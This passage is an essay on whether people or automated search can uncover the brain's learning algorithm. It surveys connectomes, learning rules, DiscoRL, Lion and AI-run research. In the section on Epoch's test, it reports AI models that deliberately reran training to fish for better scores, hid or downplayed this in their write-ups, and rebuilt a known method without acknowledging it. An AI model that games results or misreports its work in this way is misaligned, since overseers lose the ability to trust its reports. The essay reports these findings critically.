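*BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaGenome and several other models in November. It measured accuracy mainly by correlation, where 1 means that predictions rise and fall perfectly in step with the measurements and 0 means no relationship. AlphaGenome's correlation was 0.53 for a mutation's average effect across two types of human cell, and 0.40 for the difference between the mutation's effects in the two types. In another test, the models had to identify a tissue from its predicted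 gene activity. AlphaGenome chose the right one of 51 tissues 69% of the time, compared with 2% expected by chance and 99% achievable with real measurements from other people.

The models do worst on how mutations combine. Bjerregaard and colleagues define the interaction between two mutations by

combined effect = effect of the first + effect of the second + interaction

If one mutation raises a gene's activity by 2 units, another raises it by 3, and both together raise it by 9, the interaction is 4. When a model called NTv3 predicted how pairs of mutations affect the way cells edit a gene's message, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the measured combined effect but only 0.05 with the measured interaction. Some of that failure comes from the data, because repeated measurements of the interaction had a correlation of only 0.17 with each other. But a model can predict the combined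 effect of two mutations quite well by adding up their separate effects, without having learned how they influence each other.

Another model, Evo 2, learns by predicting missing or upcoming letters of DNA, much as a language model predicts words. In the stretches of DNA from one experiment, it filled in 55% of the hidden letters correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing. But its scores for mutations in the same stretches barely correlated with the mutations' effects (0.045), so a model can predict letters much better than chance without being able to predict what changing them does.

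Bjerregaard and colleagues mention that AI models have guided the design of working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. A virus is far simpler than a brain, but the example shows that automated search may produce a functioning genome before people can explain one. AlphaGenome's predictions stop at molecules. To get from those predictions to a circuit of neurons, someone would still have to work out how the brain grows.

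### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

Studying brains directly avoids the problem of growth, but it requires methods that show how a complicated machine processes information. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested some of the usual methods on a machine that people already understood, the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that powered early Apple and Atari computers. It has 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a working simulation from its wiring.

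Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Then they analysed the recordings as if they knew nothing about how computers work.

First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists learn from patients with brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Each of these is part of a basic operation, such as adding or copying numbers, that one game needed and another didn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

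They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, because neuroscientists often describe neurons by what they respond to. They found several with a strong relationship, although tracking brightness was not those transistors' function. A method that searched all the recordings for shared patterns found the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations. But none of the methods produced an engineer's account of the chip, in which it fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to the right place.

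There are good reasons to think a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. One broken transistor can stop a chip, whereas people lose neurons without noticing. Unlike a brain, the chip does almost everything one step at a time, and its design doesn't change as it runs. Neurons also differ visibly in shape and chemistry, which gives biologists clues that identical transistors don't. Damage to a brain area is often more informative than damage to a single transistor; for example, it can leave people unable to recognise faces. Commercial games are also a strange choice of behaviour to study. A careful experimenter would have run very simple programs and changed one instruction at a time, much as vision researchers show animals plain stripes before films.

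Jonas and Kording acknowledged many of the differences between brains and chips, but argued that methods should work on a simple system with perfect data before anyone trusts them on a brain. That is reasonable, though a method could still work better on brains than on chips.

The 6502 is legible to people, since a small team designed it and students can learn how it works from a textbook. Methods that collect a huge amount of data can still miss a design that people find easy to understand once somebody explains it. Edmund therefore can't treat the slow progress of neuroscience as strong evidence that people can't work out the brain's algorithm, and Gottfried can't assume that more recordings will reveal it.

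Copying a system is easier than explaining it. The enthusiasts got their simulation to play *Donkey Kong* by reproducing every connection, without needing to know what any part was for. Neuroscientists have begun to map real nervous systems in enough detail to try something similar.

### Wiring maps of worms, flies and mice

The first nearly complete wiring map of a nervous system was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. Its 302 neurons have about 7,000 synapses, and *A critique of pure learning* notes that the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next within an inbred strain. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that does everything a worm does. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron.

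In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring map suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel to cells they don't touch. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues simulated 136 of the neurons and a body, and the virtual worm wriggled towards food in a zigzag as real worms do. But they had used an automated search to set the strengths of the connections, so the behaviour didn't come from the map alone.

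Fruit flies have provided better results. In 2024 a collaboration called FlyWire published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a very simple simulation. All the neurons worked in the same way, adding up their inputs and firing when the total passed a threshold. The researchers used each neuron's main chemical messenger to decide whether it would excite or inhibit others. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions the team tested.

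That success is surprising, because biologists have long complained about such simple neurons. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 scheme, the original basis for artificial neural networks, is "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. The fly simulation used only slightly more realistic neurons. But Cobb's complaint was mainly about how real nervous systems are wired, and Shiu and colleagues took their wiring from a real fly. Their result suggests that simulations of at least some behaviours can leave out a great deal of biological detail.

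Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system and used gradient descent to adjust the unknown properties of its neurons until the network could detect motion. The model's neurons then behaved much like those in real flies, in agreement with 26 earlier studies. This worked because the researchers knew what the system was for. Nobody could yet do the same for general intelligence, because "learn anything a person can learn" is much harder to turn into a training goal than "detect motion".

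The largest mammalian map of this type covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. The MICrONS project published the map in 2025, and it contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' activity with their connections. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, even after allowing for how close together they were. People can understand this simple rule, but it describes the result of growth and learning rather than how either one works.

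The main limitation of wiring maps for Gottfried's purposes is that they show a brain's connections at a single moment rather than how they change, because researchers have to kill the animal and slice its brain to make one. Even a perfect map of an adult human brain would be more like a list of a neural network's trained weights than the program that trained them. Maps of many animals at different ages would help, and even a single map can show which neurons a learning rule could act on.

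### Learning rules that biologists have found

Biologists have already worked out parts of some learning rules by watching connections change. One of the clearest examples is in the fruit fly's main learning centre. Each smell activates a small share of the roughly 2,000 cells on each side of the brain that represent smells. If a fly receives an electric shock at about the same time, certain neurons release dopamine there. The cells that were active then lose some of their influence over neurons that encourage the fly to approach. To a first approximation,

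change in connection = −rate × activity of the smell cell × dopamine

Silent cells have an activity of zero, so their connections stay the same, and the fly learns to avoid only the smell that came with the shock. Toshihide Hige and colleagues showed directly in 2015 that the active cells' connections weaken. The real process is more complicated, since timing matters and memories fade, but people have found the basic rule and can write it on one line.

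Another example comes from the mouse hippocampus, a structure that helps to form memories. Many of its neurons fire only when the animal is in a particular place. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported that one long burst of electrical activity could give a neuron a new preferred place almost at once. The burst strengthened inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after it. Under textbook rules of learning, a connection between two neurons strengthened only if both were active within a fraction of a second of each other, and usually only after many repetitions.

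These discoveries are good evidence against the most pessimistic version of Edmund's view. Evolution produced both rules without favouring ones that people would find easy to understand, yet people described them in ordinary terms. But learning to associate a smell with a shock is much simpler than learning algebra. The hard part in the cortex is deciding which of billions of connections to change when a long chain of thought turns out to be wrong, and neither rule solves that problem.

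### Predicting brain activity without explaining it

A different approach is to let neural networks find the patterns in brain recordings. Stanford's Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a network on recordings from mice that were watching action films. According to Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, this "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex can predict how neurons would respond to new images. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces Meta's TRIBE v2, which does something similar with human brain scans. The model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. It predicts brain responses to video, sound and language, including those of people it was not trained on.

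Neuroscientists disagree about what AI models of the brain can teach them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) says that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on these models, hoping the models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. In November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

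The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives a reason for optimism. It reports that the models can partly generalise across species, brain regions and tasks, which suggests that activity in groups of neurons follows rules that machines can learn. It also raises the question of whether people will be able to understand those rules, which is a smaller version of the dispute between Gottfried and Edmund.

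A model can predict brain activity well without working like a brain, because very different mechanisms can produce similar outputs. For instance, language models trained only on text can predict activity in the part of the brain that processes sound. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues that a high score for resembling the brain is rarely enough to explain such a match. The researchers who wrote it developed a method for finding and disturbing particular mechanisms inside a language model to test which ones were responsible for it.

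This suggests a more modest use for the models. A digital twin is still a neural network with unreadable weights, but researchers can inspect all of it, repeat any experiment exactly and try millions of images in a day, none of which they can do with a mouse. They can then check the most interesting results in real animals. The MICrONS researchers used a digital twin in roughly this way to study which neurons connect.

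The twin would be more useful to Gottfried if it also learned as a mouse does. A model that predicts how an adult mouse's neurons respond to a film captures some of what the brain does after learning. To find the learning algorithm, researchers would have to predict how those responses change over weeks as the animal learns a skill, and then explain why they change.

### A $500 million bet on the brain's algorithm

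The startup Flourish hopes to find the brain's core algorithm and use it to build AI, which makes it close to a commercial bet on the legibility hypothesis. In June 2026, it raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money and that the other investors included GV, the investment arm of Google's parent company.

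Flourish's method is to develop AI models inspired by the brain, and one of its aims is to cut AI's electricity use. The company estimates that a human brain processes information with about a thirtieth of the energy of a data-centre graphics card. But low power use would be a poor test of whether Flourish had found the algorithm. Brains save energy partly because of how neurons work as hardware. For instance, neurons send signals only occasionally, and engineers could imitate that in a chip without knowing how the brain learns. The right algorithm might also use a lot of power on ordinary hardware. A much better sign would be a model that learned a wide range of subjects from about as much experience as a person needs, along with an explanation of why it worked.

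Earlier attempts of this kind have been disappointing. Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the neocortex works and build intelligent machines on the same principles. The company has published a detailed theory of how columns of cortical cells might model objects, but has not produced a general AI. Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate rat cortex, said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. He then helped launch the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and produced useful brain atlases and software, but not an artificial human brain.

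Neither project had a complete map of a fly brain, the MICrONS map or today's cell atlases when it began, so Flourish is starting from a better position. The $500 million shows that its investors consider success possible and potentially very valuable. They could reasonably have invested even if they agreed with Edmund that Flourish will probably fail, because a small chance of owning the algorithm for general intelligence might be worth far more than $2.5 billion.

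## Whether people or automated search find learning algorithms

Edmund thinks people should stop trying to decipher the genome's algorithm and should instead build machines to discover it. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes instead expects people to design the learning algorithm, though he agrees that automated search will produce most of an AGI's knowledge.

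### Byrnes's division of labour

Byrnes argues that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are "horrifically complicated". The search has to run them millions of times, and a person could write them if they were simpler. An image classifier meets both conditions. It can label thousands of pictures a second, and it needs more detail about things like the shapes and colours of trucks than anyone could write down.

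Learning algorithms meet neither condition. Engineers often run a single one for weeks on a supercomputer, so an automated search could not try many. Byrnes also expects learning algorithms, including the cortex's, to be fairly simple.

Byrnes sees the same pattern in the history of AI, where people invented, understood and programmed "every learning algorithm you've ever heard of". One of his examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game *StarCraft II*. It learned by a complicated mixture of methods, but people wrote all of them, except perhaps for the values of some settings. Byrnes is happy for an automated search to choose settings, but he doubts that a search will discover the algorithm's principles while the programmers have no idea how the algorithm works.

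He also expects an algorithm found by search to run slowly. Suppose a neural network needs to sort a list, and its programmers didn't foresee this. The search has to build a sorting method from the available operations, which mostly multiply grids of numbers. A programmer who foresaw the need would write ordinary sorting code, which might run orders of magnitude faster. A team that designed its own algorithm would therefore have an advantage even over a team whose search succeeded.

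The argument that search takes too much computation depends on every trial being long. If learning rules that do well on small problems usually do well on large ones too, a search can test huge numbers of rules on small problems and run only the best one on a supercomputer. Several groups have tried this.

### AutoML-Zero and Lion

Byrnes's historical claim was already slightly too strong when he made it. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google had published AutoML-Zero, a system that evolved learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. These parts could use only basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers. The system repeatedly took a few programs at random, copied the best one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

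On small tasks, such as telling two kinds of picture apart, the search found a two-layer neural network and a form of gradient descent to train it. It then added refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights from different stages of training. The final program was right about 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a similar network designed by people. It is mildly encouraging for Gottfried that blind trial and error mostly rediscovered existing ideas, since this suggests that good learning algorithms may resemble the ones people invent, although the researchers had chosen operations and tasks that suited those methods.

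In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, also mostly at Google, reported a more useful discovery. They were looking for a better optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes to a network's weights. Their search started from AdamW, a widely used optimiser that people had designed, and altered its code. After the researchers had deleted the lines that made no difference, the winner was short enough to write out. They called it Lion:

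direction = sign of (0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × slope)

new weight = old weight − step size × (direction + decay × old weight)

new momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × slope

Momentum is a running average of earlier slopes. The sign is +1 or −1, so Lion moves every weight by the same amount however steep its slope, apart from the decay term. That term pulls weights towards zero. Lion cut the computation needed to train some image models to as little as a fifth, and Google used it in its advertising system. On language models, it did about as well as the standard optimiser or slightly better.

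An automated search found Lion before anyone had a theory that predicted it. Later in 2023, Lizhang Chen and colleagues explained the rule by showing that it minimises the error while keeping the size of every weight below a limit that depends on the decay setting.

Byrnes could fairly call Lion a modified human design, because the search started from AdamW. People have also kept inventing optimisers themselves. In October 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, which cut the time to train a small language model in a public speed contest from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

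### The rule in *Nature*

Byrnes knew that some researchers use one learning process to improve another, which they call meta-learning. He thought they were mostly adjusting human designs, and he found it telling that any exceptions had not produced state-of-the-art results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) had already described one exception, an entire learning rule that a search found in toy tasks and that could compete with human-designed rules on a much harder benchmark. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a stronger method, DiscoRL, in *Nature*, with state-of-the-art results.

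In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to get more reward, such as points in a video game. The learning rule determines how the agent changes in response to what happened. DiscoRL searches for a rule as follows:

1. Many agents play games, each in its own copy of a game. An agent is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action, along with extra numbers that have no assigned meaning.
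2. A second network, the meta-network, reads an agent's recent actions, rewards and outputs. It then produces targets, which are the probabilities and extra numbers that the agent should move towards.
3. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards the targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless.
4. After some of these updates, the system measures how well the agents play. It works backwards through the updates to calculate how each weight in the meta-network should change to make the agents play better.
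5. The process repeats, with new agents replacing old ones from time to time. At the end the researchers freeze the meta-network, which is now a learning rule, and use it to train new agents from scratch.

They first ran the search on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule, Disco57, outperformed many human-designed rules, both on those games and on some the search had not used. They then added harder games and produced Disco103, named after its 103 training environments. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), that search used 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 60 hours, or about 14 years on one core.

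Oh and colleagues report that the rules also worked for much larger agents and longer training than the search used. This directly answers Byrnes's argument about compute, because it means a search doesn't have to test every candidate at full size.

But Disco103 is not better in every setting. Gaspard trained small networks for 4 million steps on six games, with lists of numbers as input instead of images. DQN, a rule that people designed and published in *Nature* in 2015, beat Disco103 on four of the six. In a game about landing a spacecraft, for example, DQN averaged 188 points and Disco103 averaged 94. Disco103 won clearly on the Atari game *Q\*bert*, by 874 to 409. Scores varied a lot among the five agents that Gaspard trained with each rule.

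Gaspard also ran a much smaller search, on sixteen games generated by random neural networks. After about 616 hours of GPU time, the rule it found did better than its random starting point on all 26 test games, but worse than DQN on most of them. A small search can therefore find a rule that works, but so far it has taken a far larger one to beat rules designed by people.

### What people had decided in advance

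DiscoRL's search started from a framework that people had designed. They had decided that agents should maximise reward, that gradient descent should train both networks, and that the rule should work by giving agents targets. They had also designed the networks and chosen the games. The search couldn't have found an approach to learning that didn't fit this framework, however long it ran.

The choice of games also matters. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that agents in the search always learned alone, in games that didn't change as they improved, so it was unclear how well Disco103 would work for an agent whose teammate was also learning. Natural selection, by contrast, acted on animals that lived among other learners.

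DiscoRL is a counterexample to Byrnes's claim that no search had produced a leading learning algorithm. It is consistent with his broader view that people will supply the main ideas, since people supplied most of DiscoRL's. Still, the search found the part of the learning rule that determines what an agent should learn from its experience, which is much more than choosing a few settings.

### Whether anyone can explain it

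Nobody can yet write down how Disco103 works, as people can for Lion. But Oh and colleagues found that agents came to use the initially meaningless numbers to predict events some way ahead, such as large rewards, and how undecided the agents would be between actions.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls Disco103's internal machinery "an uninspected black box" and examines one part of it, the memory that the meta-network carries from one update to the next. Luo erased this memory after every update, changing nothing else, and tested the rule on Catch, a game in which the agent has to catch a falling ball. The intact rule still worked when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand, but the rule without memory stopped working well when rewards were a tenth of their normal size or less.

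In another experiment, Luo reversed the controls partway through training. DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103 when both relearned from stores of past experience of the same size. Disco103 had seemed to recover better when the stores differed in size, which might have led researchers to credit its rule with an ability to adapt that it doesn't have.

In 2022 a team used a neural network to search for one component of a reinforcement learning rule, studied what the network had learned, and wrote a formula that captured it. The formula worked well on tasks the team had not used in the search.

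Disco103 will probably be harder to turn into a formula. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compared several ways to search for learning rules and found that searches for readable formulas don't scale well to rules that have a memory or take many inputs. Disco103 does both. This is some support for Edmund, because a search that rewards only performance, and can express its answer in a large network, doesn't select for rules that people can read.

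### Searches that write readable code

In a newer kind of search, a language model proposes changes to ordinary code. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started with working programs for three human-designed rules, including DQN. The language model rewrote up to five parts of each program, such as the part that measures error, and the system trained agents to see which versions were better.

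The search improved on the starting program in all 26 combinations of rule and task that the researchers tried. The median gain was between 32% and 84%, depending on the rule. However, the starting programs were often weak. When the researchers started from better open-source programs on nine of the tasks, the median gain was only 2.6%.

Separate searches kept finding the same changes. For two of the three rules, 21 of the 22 winning programs used an error measure that gives less weight to unusually large errors, which statisticians have done for decades. The researchers could also read a program to find out why it had done poorly. On one task the gain was only 1.4%, and they saw that the search had left three of the five parts unchanged. They concluded that the search had not explored enough, and when they gave it a better starting program, the gain rose to 27.3%.

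The project also shows why Byrnes worries about how much computation a search needs. Fully testing 230 candidate programs would have taken about 1,330 hours of graphics-card time. The researchers reduced this to about 87 hours by giving most candidates only a short trial. But a program's score depends partly on luck, which makes short trials risky, and even long ones can mislead. In one robot-arm task, the same program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three full runs that differed only in their random numbers.

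Byrnes's prediction that the products of search would run slowly doesn't apply here, because the result is normal code that a programmer could have written. The results also favor legibility, but that is because the language model learned from human writing and so proposes the sort of change a person might. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) tried to avoid familiar ideas by forbidding the standard mechanisms of reinforcement learning. After some tuning, the rules it found were competitive on several common tasks. Even so, a search that draws on human ideas is weak evidence about how readable the products of evolution are, because evolution had no human ideas to draw on.

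### Learning inside a trained language model

Language models are a different kind of counterexample, because gradient descent, rather than a programmer, produced their ability to learn from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed.

Byrnes's main reply is that AGI needs a different kind of learning. GPT-3 could work things out within a limited stretch of text, but it couldn't keep building on what it had learned unless its developers trained it further. People don't have separate periods of training and use. What someone works out in the first five minutes of a problem becomes part of what they know, and they use it in the next five. Byrnes thinks developers who already had one algorithm for open-ended learning, the one that trains the model, would keep it running rather than use it to produce a second one.

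He also sees a problem with training a model to learn. If developers reward a model for reading a biology textbook and answering questions about it, the model can succeed either by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. The more it knows at the start, the less its reward depends on learning. On his account, evolution avoided this problem because the genome was too small to hold the knowledge.

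Developers can get around the problem in simple cases by making up new tasks. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers to predict the outputs of mathematical functions from a few examples. Each set of examples came from a new random function, so remembering earlier functions was no help. For linear functions, the trained networks did almost as well as the standard statistical method. Gradient descent had found a learning algorithm because nothing else would have worked. This approach is much harder to use for a subject like biology, because developers would have to make up endless new versions of the subject.

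Byrnes called this possibility the weakest part of his argument. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games has weakened that part further, but not his point about long-term learning.

### How much searching evolution did

Edmund's approach also has to work with the resources people have. Evolution shows that a blind search can find an algorithm for general intelligence, but it took a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years.

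Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered what it would take to repeat this search on computers in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They took 10^25 as a rough figure for the number of neurons alive at one time, most of them in insects and other small animals, and a billion years as a generous length for the search. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is

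10^25 neurons × 1,000 operations per second × 3 × 10^16 seconds = 3 × 10^44 operations

A detailed simulation of each neuron would multiply this by a million or more.

Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made a similar estimate in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which tried to predict when AI would transform the world. She calculated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 10^41 operations, over 2 million billion times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. She called this figure the evolution anchor.

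Her genome anchor was much lower, at around 10^33 operations. It assumes that the system has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and that testing each version takes a long stretch of simulated life. Ten years of life for a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, so 10^33 is enough for about 3 billion such lives. Cotra gave each of the two anchors only 10% weight in her forecast.

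These estimates could be far too low. They leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Evolution may also have been extremely lucky, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom discussed. If intelligent life arose on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone able to wonder about it would still live on a planet where it had arisen, so our existence can't show that one planet's worth of searching is usually enough. Complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and in birds, which suggests that luck wasn't needed to get that far, but this isn't evidence about the last step to human intelligence.

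There are also good reasons to think the estimates are too high. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction rather than intelligence, while engineers could select for intelligence directly. Most of the neurons in the calculation belonged to animals that were not becoming more intelligent. Mutations are also random, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every weight at once. DiscoRL found a strong learning rule in 60 hours largely because it used direct selection and gradients, and because people had already designed much of the system.

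Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that the amount of computation evolution used is almost no guide to how much a very different method would need. Byrnes replied to Cotra along similar lines that year. He argued that if people design the learning algorithm, they have already done evolution's part of the work, and the main computation left is training the system once. At 10^15 operations per second, 30 years of experience takes about 10^24 operations. On these figures, repeating evolution's search for the algorithm would take about 10^17 times as much computation as training a system that people had designed.

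That is a strong reason to prefer human design if human design is possible, which is the point in dispute. Edmund's approach doesn't require repeating evolution, either. He recommends gradient descent on large networks, which has produced very capable systems with a tiny fraction of the compute in each anchor.

### AI systems as researchers

An AI system could read the literature, form a hypothesis, run experiments and explain the result, as a human researcher does. Byrnes and Edmund both leave out this possibility, which looked remote when they set out their views. This approach would differ from blind search because the AI could understand the design, and from Gottfried's plan because the researcher would not be a person.

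AI companies already use their models for part of this work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model with little instruction. It also reports that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Anthropic's statement does not cover the shifts themselves, and Gottfried is waiting for such a shift.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe a test of whether models can invent a training method. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each come up with a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-card time and no internet access. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen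 the paper that introduced SDPO.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives, but it made training much slower, and accounting for this lowers the figure to 15%. That improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. The records of their reasoning show that they did this deliberately. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

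Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so these models have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

The comparison sets a high bar for the models, because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded, and most human teams with the same budget would probably not have invented anything as good. A single task also can't show how often models would succeed on other tasks. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but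 the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Both findings will probably be out of date soon. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### When AI finds the answer and people understand it

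AI systems have done much better in mathematics, where one result from November 2026 bears closely on legibility. Researchers had tried for years to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run.

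The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had read and understood the proof. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has also verified it. So people had failed for years to find the proof, but could follow it soon after a machine found it.

The same could happen with the genome's algorithm, in which case Edmund's 1% could have been reasonable even though people understood the answer. By contrast, researchers have had Disco103, a working rule, since 2025 and still can't fully explain it.

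A learning algorithm would be harder to check than a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. Researchers would have to test a learning algorithm by training systems with it, because no similar program can confirm that it will learn what people can learn. They would also have to check the AI's account of why the algorithm works, and both models in Epoch's test produced misleading accounts of methods that did very little.

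## What the hypothesis would imply for how AGI is built

At the end of *A Dialogue on AGI*, Gottfried and Edmund each draw a conclusion about how to build AGI from an estimate of how legible the genome's algorithm is. Both conclusions need further premises, which the dialogue leaves out.

### The missing premises

Written out in full, Gottfried's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can probably deduce a functional equivalent of the genome's algorithm.
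2. Doing so would take a conceptual breakthrough about the nature of intelligence.
3. They will do it before anyone builds AGI in another way.
4. The first AGI will therefore probably come from a conceptual breakthrough.

The third premise is the weak one. If neuroscientists would have succeeded in 2060 but scaled learning produces AGI in 2030, the conclusion is false even though the first two premises are true.

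Gottfried goes further and says that creating AGI "depends on" a breakthrough, which suggests that nothing else can work. But even if people can understand the brain's algorithm, other approaches might still reach AGI. His reason to expect large networks to fail is that they need far more examples than a child does, which has nothing to do with legibility. If large networks can't reach AGI, researchers will need something new whether or not they can understand the brain's algorithm.

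Edmund's argument has gaps in similar places:

1. People almost certainly can't deduce a functional equivalent of the genome's algorithm.
2. They won't find any other route to AGI that they understand.
3. Among the routes that don't require understanding, large networks trained by gradient descent will get there first.
4. AGI therefore depends on large models and gradient-based learning.

The second premise is needed because a method could produce AGI without being a functional equivalent of the original. A functional equivalent can work quite differently from the original, but it must learn from roughly as much experience as a person needs. People might instead build AGI with a method that they understand well but that needs a thousand times as much experience, much as they flew in balloons long before they understood how birds fly.

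As for the third premise, there are several alternatives to large networks, including copied brains and evolutionary search. It is also possible that no method will work for a very long time. Doubting that people can decipher the brain is no reason to trust gradient descent. The best reason to trust it is that large networks have kept improving, which doesn't depend on any view about the genome.

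### A race with invented odds

Some illustrative numbers show how much the missing premises matter. Suppose that if the algorithm is legible, people have a 20% chance of deducing it before AGI arrives by some other route. If it isn't legible, suppose they have a 10% chance of finding a different route that they understand, and of getting there first. If p is the probability that the algorithm is legible, then

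chance that understanding wins = 0.2 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

For Gottfried, p is 0.95, which gives a 19.5% chance (0.19 + 0.005) that AGI will arrive through a breakthrough. For Edmund, p is 0.01, which gives a 10.1% chance (0.002 + 0.099). They disagree by 94 percentage points about legibility but by only 9.4 points about how AGI will arrive, and both should consider a breakthrough unlikely.

Other assumptions give very different results:

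| Understanding wins if legible | Understanding wins if not legible | Gottfried's forecast | Edmund's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% | 1% |
| 60% | 10% | 57.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 19.5% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The dialogue's last step works only if something like the top row is true. If the second column stays at 10%, the first must be above about 52% before Gottfried should expect a breakthrough to win. Edmund's forecast depends almost entirely on the second column, which no one in the dialogue discusses.

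The same numbers also limit what anyone could learn about legibility from how AGI arrives. On the original assumptions, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving without a breakthrough if the algorithm is legible and a 90% chance if it isn't. If it does arrive without one, Gottfried would have been wrong about how to build AGI, but his odds that the algorithm is legible should fall only from 19 to 1 to about 17 to 1, or from 95% to 94.4%.

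The right figure for the first column is probably lower now than it was in 2022. Language models have improved quickly since then, and neuroscientists still haven't identified the cortex's learning rule. More money for brain research could raise the figure again, which is roughly what Flourish's investors are paying for.

### The forecasts of 2010

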